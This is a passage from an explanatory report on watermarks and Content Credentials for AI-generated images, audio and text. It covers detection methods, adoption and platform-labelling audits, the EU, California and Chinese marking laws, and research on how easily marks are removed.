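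The test for Stable Signature resembles the one for green tokens. An unmarked picture should match about half of the 48 bits by luck, and fewer than one in a million would match 41 or more if the bits behave like fair coin tosses. Fernandez and colleagues adjusted their reader to make this assumption hold and checked it. Gowal and colleagues point out that the assumption usually fails for such bits, so they set SynthID's threshold using real pictures with and without the mark. Measured error rates are safer evidence than calculated ones, but a false positive rate of one in a billion is too low to measure on a test set of ordinary size.

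Many image generators are diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a pattern of rings in the Fourier transform of that starting noise, which represents the noise as a sum of waves. To find the mark, the detector runs the generator backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings.

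The ring shape is meant to help the watermark survive rotation, because rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and a ring looks the same after it has turned. Wen and colleagues also designed the pattern to survive crops, flips and changes of scale. The watermark affects the layout of the scene instead of adding a faint layer on top, and the model needs no retraining.

Tree-Ring is less practical for checking pictures from many sources because its detector needs the image model itself, and running that model backwards can be slow. That is a serious drawback if, as Gowal and colleagues expect, platforms will eventually scan most of the content shared on the web. The scheme also supports few distinct keys, which *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) attributes to Tree-Ring's difficulty in telling them apart. It would therefore be a poor way to give each of a thousand customers a separate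 mark.

Audio watermarks can use the same encoder-and-decoder method, trained on edits such as compression and background noise instead of crops and rotations. Gowal and colleagues found less research on audio than on images, possibly because the methods carry over so well. Software can mark sound while the generator is still producing it, whereas SynthID-Image can mark a picture only after it is finished.

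### Who holds the key

A detector finds only the watermark it was built for. Google's partners on SynthID include Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, but companies that share a method may not share a detector. Claude's text watermark, for example, uses Google's method with a different key, so a detector using Google's key would not find it. A teacher who wants to know whether any chatbot wrote an essay would have to ask each company separately, and their detectors would not identify text from a model with no watermark.

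Puccetti concludes that no marking method for text can work across companies unless they agree to cooperate. One proposal in the study is a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A user would submit a text once, and the service would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating company's detector. This would be far more convenient, but each added detector would raise the chance of a false positive. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts, about 3 in 10,000 would be flagged by at least one. To compensate, the service would need stricter thresholds, which would cause it to miss more short passages.

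Opening a detector to everyone is a harder problem because the text watermarks described above use the same secret to write and read the mark, whereas Content Credentials use separate keys for signing and checking. Anyone who can work out which words are green can choose red ones to erase the mark or green ones to fake it. Gowal and colleagues mention watermarks that the public could check using cryptographic signatures, but only as future work.

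A company can keep the key on its own servers and let people submit content for checking. Fact-checkers can then test content without learning the key, but attackers can too. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an influencer who posts AI-written medical advice and could keep editing the text and resubmitting it until the detector no longer found a watermark. Limiting the number of queries would slow this down, but it would also hinder a newsroom with thousands of files to check.

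Open detectors can expose honest users as well. Someone could scan a person's public posts to learn which subjects they use AI for, then use this to phish them or damage their reputation. Huang and colleagues also worry about detectors that only trusted parties can use. A company's compliance team might have good reason to check published reports, but the same key would let it test employees' private drafts.

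Huang and colleagues designed a watermark detection key that works only on certain kinds of content. A scientific conference could give each senior reviewer a key that detects watermarks in papers on one subject but not in papers on other subjects. They built a prototype and proved the scheme secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. The scheme depends on software that assigns each text to the same subject even after small edits, and it cannot stop a reviewer from misusing the key within the permitted subject.

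## How much AI output is marked, and do the marks reach the people who see it?

An ordinary viewer learns from a mark only if the generator adds it, the mark survives the upload, and the platform's software finds it and shows a label. Otherwise, the viewer has to suspect the file and run it through a detector. Researchers have measured these stages separately, mostly for images.

### Marked at generation

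In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for at least two pictures, usually one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two kinds of watermark they could find a detector for, and checked the providers' documentation for mentions of other marks.

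| Type of generator | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the provider's own model, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney | 10 | 8 |
| Runs on another company's model and names it | 15 | 6 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| Does not disclose its model | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 |

Nineteen of the generators (38 percent) marked their output, though five of them marked only some of their pictures. Twelve generators used metadata, but only five of those used Content Credentials. Eight used an invisible watermark, including Gemini, which also used metadata. Nine put a visible label on the picture, and five of those let users leave it off, in some cases by paying.

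The study counts products, so it gives ChatGPT the same weight as a little-known phone app. Large providers were much more likely to add marks, so the share of AI pictures with marks was probably higher than 38 percent. The study may also have missed watermarks that providers had not disclosed.

Coverage has grown since then. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which other companies use to build on its models. Audio followed in July and text in the EU in October, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). On the same day in May, Google's chief executive announced that Kakao and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, were also adopting SynthID (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal,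 according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026).

Some files from these companies may still lack a mark. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that some of the company's output contains no signal its checker can read, depending on the product, model, file format and date.

Default settings also matter, because many customers never change them. The French company Mistral introduced marking on December 2, 2026. Marking is always on in Vibe, its assistant, including for other companies' models that Mistral hosts there, except in tools that only transcribe speech or read scanned text. It is off by default in Mistral's API and in Studio, its developer platform. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that some customers may prefer to add their own marks later. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on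 the API will therefore send out unmarked text unless someone turns marking on or adds another system.

Microsoft 365 marks AI output automatically, according to Microsoft (2026). Word, Excel and PowerPoint files created by Copilot, its AI assistant, can carry a Content Credential, but the credential may disappear once people start editing, because C2PA doesn't yet support editing and co-authoring in Office. Office therefore also stores an identifier in the file that remains through later edits. It shows that AI assisted with the file, but not which parts. The text can also contain a watermark from the underlying model. Someone reading the file in Word won't see any of these marks on the page.

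Even developers can have trouble finding out whether a service watermarks its output. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone first gave the wrong answer, then checked with the team and confirmed that text from the API does carry the watermark.

### Why open-weight models limit coverage

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its trained parameters, called weights, and run the model on their own computers. Software separate from the weights adds most marks. It writes the metadata and selects the tokens that carry a text watermark. Whoever runs a downloaded model controls that software and can leave marking out, and often marking is off to begin with.

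For example, only two of the ten Hugging Face systems produced marked pictures, although the developers of the underlying models often add marks on their own services. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the same gap in apps built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two major suppliers of open image models. Both companies offer a watermark, but many of the apps had none that the researchers could detect. Mistral's business customers who run its software themselves can use its marking tools, but they must first supply the secret watermarking values and a signing certificate.

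Rijsbosch and colleagues would prefer developers to build the mark into the model, as Stable Signature does. Since a handful of developers supply the models behind most of these apps, their decisions could cover a large part of the market. A user would then have to remove the mark deliberately, instead of just not adding one. But this would do nothing about unmarked models that people have already downloaded, and a single capable one is enough for someone who wants to deceive. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* similarly argues that unmarked models would remain even if every mainstream platform used watermarks.

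### How uploads strip metadata

When someone uploads a picture, the platform usually makes new files from it instead of passing on the original. Its software decodes the picture into pixels, makes copies in several sizes for different screens and recompresses them. Metadata is stored beside the pixels, so it disappears unless the software copies it across. Platforms have ordinary reasons to leave it out. Smaller files save bandwidth, and a photograph's metadata can reveal where the photographer lives. C2PA acknowledged in an older version of its implementation guidance that the expert groups behind the JPEG and MPEG formats encourage stripping metadata.

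An old Content Credential copied into the new file would fail validation. To preserve the history, the platform has to sign a new manifest that includes the old one as an ingredient, or keep a copy of the old one that a watermark or fingerprint can link to.

A platform that strips metadata from uploaded files can still label them. It can read the metadata when a file arrives, record the result in its own database and show a notice beside the post. But if a viewer saves the picture and sends it to a friend, the friend gets neither the notice nor the metadata.

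Watermarks usually survive ordinary compression, but other everyday handling can defeat them. The EBU's journalists saw Google's detector miss an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. They also cite a July 2026 Reuters test in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping.

News websites give some idea of how much metadata survives publication. Every month, IPTC's crawler visits several hundred publishers and takes the main picture from up to 20 recent articles on each site. In July 2026, it found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22 percent), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other signer. Thirteen passed validation, one had an expired certificate, and one had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes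 a picture. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that by November the share had risen to 0.54 percent, or about 40 of 7,350 pictures.

These figures describe news pictures, most of which presumably came from cameras. They also don't show whether a picture without a credential lost it or never had one. But the figures for all kinds of metadata suggest that it is often stripped. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, 89.3 percent of the pictures had no embedded metadata in September 2026, compared with 80 percent in a 2018 study by the image-tracking company IMATAG.

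Publishers can avoid this if they choose to. In 2019 IMATAG found credit information on none of *USA Today*'s pictures and 31 percent of the *Washington Post*'s. In 2026 IPTC found it on 95 percent of *USA Today*'s and none of the *Post*'s. IPTC's sampling method should have produced higher figures than IMATAG's, so the *Post*'s fall is probably real. *USA Today*'s rise is too large to be an effect of sampling, since IMATAG's method would have picked up the main pictures too.

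### What the platforms showed

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested the last two stages by posting AI content itself, so it could count the missing labels exactly. In its first audit, published in October 2025, it shared 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

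For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC worked out from the results which marks each platform seemed to be reading.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google, nothing from Meta |
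| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About half | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some of Meta's images |

Most of these gaps came from mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google use a C2PA manifest to state that a picture is AI-made. Meta uses the same IPTC vocabulary but puts the statement in an ordinary metadata field instead. LinkedIn apparently checked for C2PA and ignored the ordinary field, while Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but its software couldn't interpret the more complex manifests that Google writes under a different version of the standard. LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67 percent, as one would expect of a platform that recognises two generators out of three.

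As a simple remedy, IPTC suggests that every generator write the statement in both places. This would have helped with Meta's pictures on LinkedIn, but it would not fix everything, because the device used for the upload also affected whether a label appeared. Some platforms also choose not to show what they find. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

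The March results probably overstate how often people see labels on AI content in general, because all the test items came from three large companies that had promised to mark their output. If a picture came from an open-weight model that doesn't mark its output, platforms would have no mark to read. They would have to guess from the pixels whether it was AI-generated or rely on the uploader to disclose it.

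Without a label, viewers have to check for themselves, which became easier during 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can now use Google's SynthID Detector, which covers images, video and audio from Google and several of its SynthID partners. Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, have public checkers for output from their own tools. Someone with a picture of unknown origin may still have to try several of these sites.

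### Why large totals say little about coverage

The industry's own figures sound much more impressive. In May 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* reported over 10 billion items with a SynthID watermark. Google raised the figure to 20 billion by November, and in May 2026 Pichai announced more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. Indicator reports that billions of AI posts have machine-readable signals or labels.

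These totals count marked items, but coverage also depends on how many items were generated overall. If the world's generators had produced 200 billion images and videos since SynthID's launch, 100 billion marked items would be half of the output, but if they had produced 2 trillion, it would be 5 percent. The total also rises when people use Google's generators more, even if the marked share of all AI output stays the same. Pichai said in the same speech that people had made over 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models.

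Counts of labels have the same problem. Instagram's result in March works out to six unlabelled AI images for every labelled one. At that rate, a platform could announce a billion labels while leaving six billion AI images unlabelled.

The share of AI output that is marked is hard to measure because the total includes unmarked content, which nobody can reliably recognise. Indicator avoided this problem by making its own content, and Rijsbosch and colleagues avoided it by testing generators directly. Both methods give a percentage, but only for the tools and platforms in the sample.

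A total also counts marks when they are created, before they have informed anyone. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Membership figures are an even weaker measure of whether marks reach viewers. The Content Authenticity Initiative has more than 6,000 members, and Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found in March that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures and videos from meta.ai.

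### Does everyone have to cooperate?

One explanation for the poor results is that signed metadata works only if every company that handles a file cooperates. OpenAI made this argument before it adopted SynthID, writing that platforms, creators and intermediate handlers all need to help retain metadata. If marking, upload, reading and display each worked 80 percent of the time, independently, only 41 percent of AI content would reach viewers with a label. A company that made its own stage perfect would raise the figure only to 51 percent.

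This also weakens the incentive to go first. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported that in 2025 camera makers and news publishers were each waiting for the other to adopt Content Credentials. PetaPixel found a newly released browser extension for displaying the credentials mostly useless because almost no photographs online had any.

The argument is weaker for watermarks. A watermark usually survives when a platform re-encodes a picture, even if the platform does nothing to preserve it, so fewer companies have to cooperate. The argument also doesn't explain the worst failures in Indicator's audits. Google and Meta each control the whole path from their own generators to viewers on YouTube and Instagram, yet both missed much of their own content. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms could adopt C2PA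 right away but lack the will to make it a priority.

The Content Authenticity Initiative concedes in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, its review of 2025, that open standards take longer than ordinary products because many companies have to agree on them, but it argues that this openness eventually brings adoption. It calls 2025 a turning point, citing Google's Pixel 10 phone, a professional Sony video camera that signs its footage, and the launch of C2PA's conformance program.

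Some evidence supports this view. Four of the five platforms improved between Indicator's audits, and the share of news pictures with a manifest more than doubled between July and November 2026, though from a tiny base. But the older IPTC photo metadata is also an open standard, and it has not become common over time. IMATAG found credit or copyright information in 8 percent of editorial pictures in 2018, and IPTC's crawler found it in 7.7 percent in September 2026. Publishers could leave that metadata out without penalty, whereas AI companies now have legal duties to mark their output in the EU and elsewhere.

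## What does the law require, and are AI companies complying?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI output. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must ensure that output carries a machine-readable mark and that people can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

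The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which duties apply to whom. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Who | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Company that offers a chatbot or image generator in the EU, wherever it is based | Mark the output and provide a way to detect it |
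| Company that builds its own app on another company's model | The same |
| Advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity | Label it |
| News site that publishes AI text after human review and takes editorial responsibility | None for the text |
| Private person who posts a deepfake on social media | None |
| Platform that only passes on other people's content | None, but the Commission encourages it to preserve marks |

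The last two rows show large gaps. Article 50 does not require platforms to read marks or keep them, and audits found that platforms fail to turn many marks into labels. (Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation.) A private person who posts a fake hospital photograph of a politician has no duty to label it either. The company behind the image generator still has to mark the picture, but viewers may have only that mark to rely on.

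Open-weight models also fall partly outside the rules. Article 50 covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not the models inside them. A developer that publishes only a model's weights is encouraged to build in a mark, but the legal duty falls on whoever turns the weights into a product. This division may also explain why Mistral can leave marking off by default in its API, where the customer often supplies the finished system.

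The Commission does not require marks on source code, single words, image captions or messages that only machines read. It also exempts standard editing, such as correcting grammar or removing red-eye, and counts translation as a minor alteration. The pharmacist's translated dosage leaflet could therefore lawfully be unmarked. A summary of the leaflet would need a mark, and so would a photograph if AI removed a person from it in a way that changed its meaning.

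Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add marks and detectors, and nobody has to mark output generated before August 2. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

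National authorities enforce these rules, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone can file a complaint. Poland's AI office opened on October 28 and was the first national enforcement body of its kind in the EU, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The Polish office can inspect companies, order them to fix a system or stop using it, and impose fines.

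### What "technically feasible" means

Under Article 50, marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Effective tools let people tell a system's output from other content, and interoperable tools work across companies. A reliable detector is accurate on unaltered content, and a robust one stays accurate after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.

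The European Commission judges feasibility by the available technology, not by one company's budget. A provider doesn't have to use a method that is still experimental or unavailable on the market. If an attacker defeats its watermark with a technique that no available watermark can resist, the provider has not necessarily broken the law. A provider that skipped an established method for lack of engineering time would have a much weaker defence. Cost still matters as a separate factor. Providers must also update their marks as the technology improves.

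### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026 and later assessed as adequate. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) consider no single technique good enough yet for content that can spread online, so they call for two layers of marking on most output.

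| Output | Marks under the Code |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | The same |
| Free text, such as a chatbot's answer, from about 200 tokens | Watermark only |
| Free text under 200 tokens | None |
| Output that cannot leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer |

Free text gets only one layer because it has nowhere to carry metadata. Bontcheva and colleagues judged that current watermarks reach a basic level of reliability at the limit of 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and they expect this length to fall. Under the green-list formula, a 200-token passage needs 129 green tokens to pass the strict threshold of z = 4, so a weak pattern would go undetected even at that length. Companies may also log or fingerprint their output, but neither method alone satisfies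 the Code.

The metadata has to record little more than whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code encourages companies to add the system's name, the provider's name and the time, and leaves the model's version optional.

Article 50 requires a detector as well as a mark, so signatories must offer a free way to check for their marks. The detector must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Its results must be understandable and, where feasible, show whether they came from metadata or a watermark. Users can request a signed copy of the result, which a journalist could keep as evidence of what the detector reported on a given day.

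As an exception, companies may limit detectors for free text to verified experts, such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, because false or uncertain results are more likely with free text. Anthropic's private preview of its text detector fits this exception. Ordinary readers may therefore have no way to check whether a text came from a company's chatbot, even if the company follows the Code in full.

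The Code also aims to reduce the need to try one company's detector after another. By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt at least one common approach: accepting queries through a standard interface, putting a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, or sharing a detector with other companies. A signpost would spare a newsroom most of the searching, though someone who removed the watermark might remove the signpost too.

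Providers must test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards, including against cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. The Code sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, each company uses its own tests and chooses which attacks are plausible enough to include. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but they have no common threshold for judging the results.

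Deployers who sign the second section agree to use an icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent label, that people notice without clicking. Audio deepfakes must open with a short spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers and 219 had signed its section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). There were 266 signatories in all, so 56 had signed both. The providers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI, which makes Grok, were not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI output the Code covers, because organisations such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council also signed the provider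 section.

Companies can legally decline to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), those that do must show by other means that they comply with the law, and may have to compare their own measures with the Code's point by point. They can also expect more requests for information. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories did what the Code requires, although signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

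### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led work on the Code's provider section described the two sets of rules as aligned. Both require a hidden mark and a free detector, but California's law does not require marks in text, and its marks for images, audio and video must carry more information.

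The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, as it stood in early September, required each mark to include, where feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A user who could read these details would know which model card to look for. The mark also had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. If a provider learned that a licensee had disabled the marks, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

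Senate Bill 1000, enacted on September 30 and effective immediately, extended California's law to any generative system that the public can use in the state. The law had previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The bill also changed the requirements for marks, detectors and licences. In the August version that TechInformed described, providers could rely on a third party's checking tool and no longer had to offer users a visible label. The bill's findings described provenance technology as "still developing".

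An earlier amendment, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), addresses a gap in the EU's rules on platforms. From January 1, 2027, social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass-messaging services with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when it exists, let them inspect it, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is feasible. Content Credentials would probably qualify, but a company's private watermark might not, because the duty covers only data that follows a published standard.

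The amendment also bars sites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly hosting any that don't add the required marks. This reaches open-weight models more directly than Article 50 does, though it can't affect copies that people already have. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must embed provenance data by default, to the extent feasible, and give users a choice about including it. More real photographs would then carry provenance data, which few have now. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Consumer Reports among the bill's supporters and the Consumer Technology Association among its opponents.

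The penalty in California is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. At one violation per day, a full year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could pay far more easily than an EU fine of 3 percent of turnover.

China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on September 1, 2025, and give duties to more parties. Providers must put visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check the metadata and label a post as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. Users must declare AI content that they post, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge a label. A user can ask the provider for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six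 months. Chinese viewers should therefore see more labels than they would under the EU rules alone, but the people who make the content should have less anonymity.

### The first test of the detectors

Soon after the European and Californian rules took effect, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, looked for the detectors that the laws require. They chose thirteen companies whose services appeared to exceed California's threshold of a million monthly users:

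- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok

The researchers ran 243 tests. Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among those that did, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator.

The missing detectors are the more serious finding. Robust watermarks are hard to make, but a company with a million users can easily build a web page that checks a file's metadata. In August, lacking a detector was mainly a problem under Californian law, since systems already on the EU market had until December to comply. The misses are harder to judge legally. A detector can miss an image because the generator never marked it, because something damaged the mark, or because the software is poor, and only some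 of these would suggest a breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all marked more of their output as the EU's second deadline approached. But 凤凰网 reported on December 2 that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marks and detectors, so companies could not always tell which standard to follow. Repeating the August test now would be more informative, because the EU's grace period is over and California's user threshold is gone.

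### Objections to mandatory marking

One objection is that marks could expose people. A dissident who makes a satirical video, or a source who has a chatbot rewrite a leaked memo, has good reason to fear a hidden identifier. The European Commission replies that Article 50 concerns how content was made, not who made it. It says marking and detection should not use information about the creator, and companies should delete other personal data as soon as a check is finished. The Code likewise requires companies to delete submitted content immediately after a check. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) barred detector operators from keeping any personal provenance data they found.

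These rules remove most of the danger from the mark itself, but not from the company's other records. California's unique identifier need not name anyone, but if a company also stores which account generated each identifier, a court order or data breach could expose that link. The EU's simpler mark is safer in this respect but less useful for tracing a fake.

Another complaint is that a yes-or-no label reads the same for a retouched photograph and an invented scene, as the wording of Google's detector did in the cases Full Fact investigated.

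The exemption for standard editing answers part of the complaint. It also protects people with disabilities who speak through a synthetic voice, as long as the software only conveys their own words. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to show whether AI generated or modified the content, and which part, but that detail is optional. It is also hard to predict what the exemption covers. If a job applicant who writes in her second language has a chatbot correct her grammar, the letter needs no mark, but it probably does if the chatbot rewrites her sentences in a different style. She may not know whether her letter is exempt, and an employer who learned of the watermark might treat both letters as machine-written.

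California and the EU both limit the duty to what is feasible, which addresses the objection that their laws ask for something nobody can build. Without that limit, "extraordinarily difficult to remove" would be an impossible standard, because ordinary software can delete metadata and no text watermark is close to permanent.

The opposite worry is that companies could excuse almost any weak mark as the best available. The objective reading of "feasible" helps prevent this, and so does the Code's two-layer minimum, because a regulator can easily see when a layer is missing. Showing that a watermark is weaker than it should be is much harder, because there are no agreed benchmarks. For now, the laws will probably do more to get companies to add marks than to make those marks hard to remove.

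### What compliance tells a user

Even if a provider follows the Code perfectly, a reader may still receive a 150-token answer with no mark, a longer one whose mark can be read only with a detector the public can't use, or a picture made before the rules took effect. Even a readable mark on a picture may show only that AI was involved. Compliance is therefore evidence that a company has a process for marking and checking its output, not that anyone can trace a particular item.

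Bontcheva and colleagues write that labels are not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy. Under the AI Act, a system can also meet the marking rules and still be unlawful to use. For example, the Act bans emotion-recognition software in the workplace even if the employer discloses it.

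## How easily can marks be removed?

A screenshot is enough to remove a Content Credential, and platforms often drop credentials on upload. A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the pixels or the words. Removing it means changing the content, and too much change spoils the content. Removal studies therefore measure how often the detector stops finding the mark and how much the attack reduces quality.

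The studies also assume different attackers. Someone who crops a holiday picture may damage the watermark without meaning to. A deliberate attacker may know nothing about the scheme, know its published design but not its key, or be able to submit altered copies to the detector and see which ones pass. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these cases the study assumed.

### Ordinary edits

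Good image watermarks survive most everyday handling. In the tests reported in *Hide&Seek* (2026), detectors still found watermarks from the two sturdier schemes, one of them Tree-Ring, in every picture after most simple edits. SynthID has a similar reputation. An Ars Technica article is titled *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), and a French article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression.

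Text watermarks can also survive light editing. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) altered 100 texts marked with Unigram, a variant of the green-list scheme that uses the same green list throughout. The table gives the average z-score after each kind of change. Unmarked text averaged −0.5.

| Change to the text | Average z-score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 7.3 |
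| Translating into another language and back | 6.0 to 6.5 |
| Deleting some words | 6.1 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 5.5 |
| Rewriting with the most effective paraphrasing model | 0.9 |

Only the paraphrase brought the average below 4, the strict threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. Swapping in synonyms raised the number of grammatical errors from about 3 per text to 31. The paraphrase left almost no grammatical errors, but it moved further from the original meaning than translation did.

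Unigram's fixed list helps it here, because in the original green-list scheme changing a single token can disturb the evidence from two.

### The argument that every watermark can be removed

Better engineering might seem to be the answer, but there is a limit to what it can achieve. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without seriously harming quality. They prove that no watermark can be strong if two premises hold:

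1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original was.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a manageable number of these changes can lead from one good answer to any other.

Suppose a student has a watermarked essay on the causes of the First World War. She changes a few words at random, keeps the change if the essay is no worse and discards it otherwise, and repeats this many times. The essay can end up giving different causes for the war, because any version that would get the same grade is just as useful to her.

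The second premise implies that her essay eventually becomes a random pick from all the good essays on the subject, unrelated to the one she started with. Because a usable detector must rarely flag honest writers' work, it can flag only a small share of good essays and is very unlikely to flag hers. Keeping the watermark's key secret doesn't help, because she never uses the key.

A designer can't escape by leaving the attacker fewer good answers to move between, because the watermark needs that freedom as well.

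Zhang and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve, partly because a model that can write an answer should also be able to grade one. They also imagine asking a very capable model for an answer that meets an arbitrary mathematical condition so strict that probably only one good answer satisfies it, which would leave no room for a watermark. Models in 2023 could not follow such instructions.

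A version of the attack cut the average z-score for Kirchenbauer's green list from 6.2 to 1.6, and cut the scores for two other text schemes to similar or lower levels. When GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals, it preferred the originals only slightly, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves a related result without this step-by-step walk. It shows that no scheme can at once find all its own marked content, reject unmarked content, be undetectable without the key and survive every change that preserves quality. Roughly, if nobody without the key can tell a marked picture from an unmarked one, the two are equally good. Replacing the marked picture with the unmarked one then counts as a change that preserves quality, so the detector would have to accept a picture that it should reject.

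Watermarks still have uses despite both results. Zhang and colleagues accept that a weak watermark, one that resists only a known set of changes, can keep AI text out of training data or make cheating on homework less convenient. But they claim it "will not foil a determined attacker".

### Do the premises hold in practice?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both premises on text. They had a large open model write 270 texts marked with three schemes, Kirchenbauer's and two that account for the meaning of the preceding words. They applied seven kinds of edit, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document, with up to 1,000 changes per text.

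To test the second premise, the researchers gave a language model an altered text and two possible starting texts, and asked which one the altered text came from. If the changes had produced a random good answer, the model could only have guessed. Instead, it answered correctly in 98.8 percent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest.

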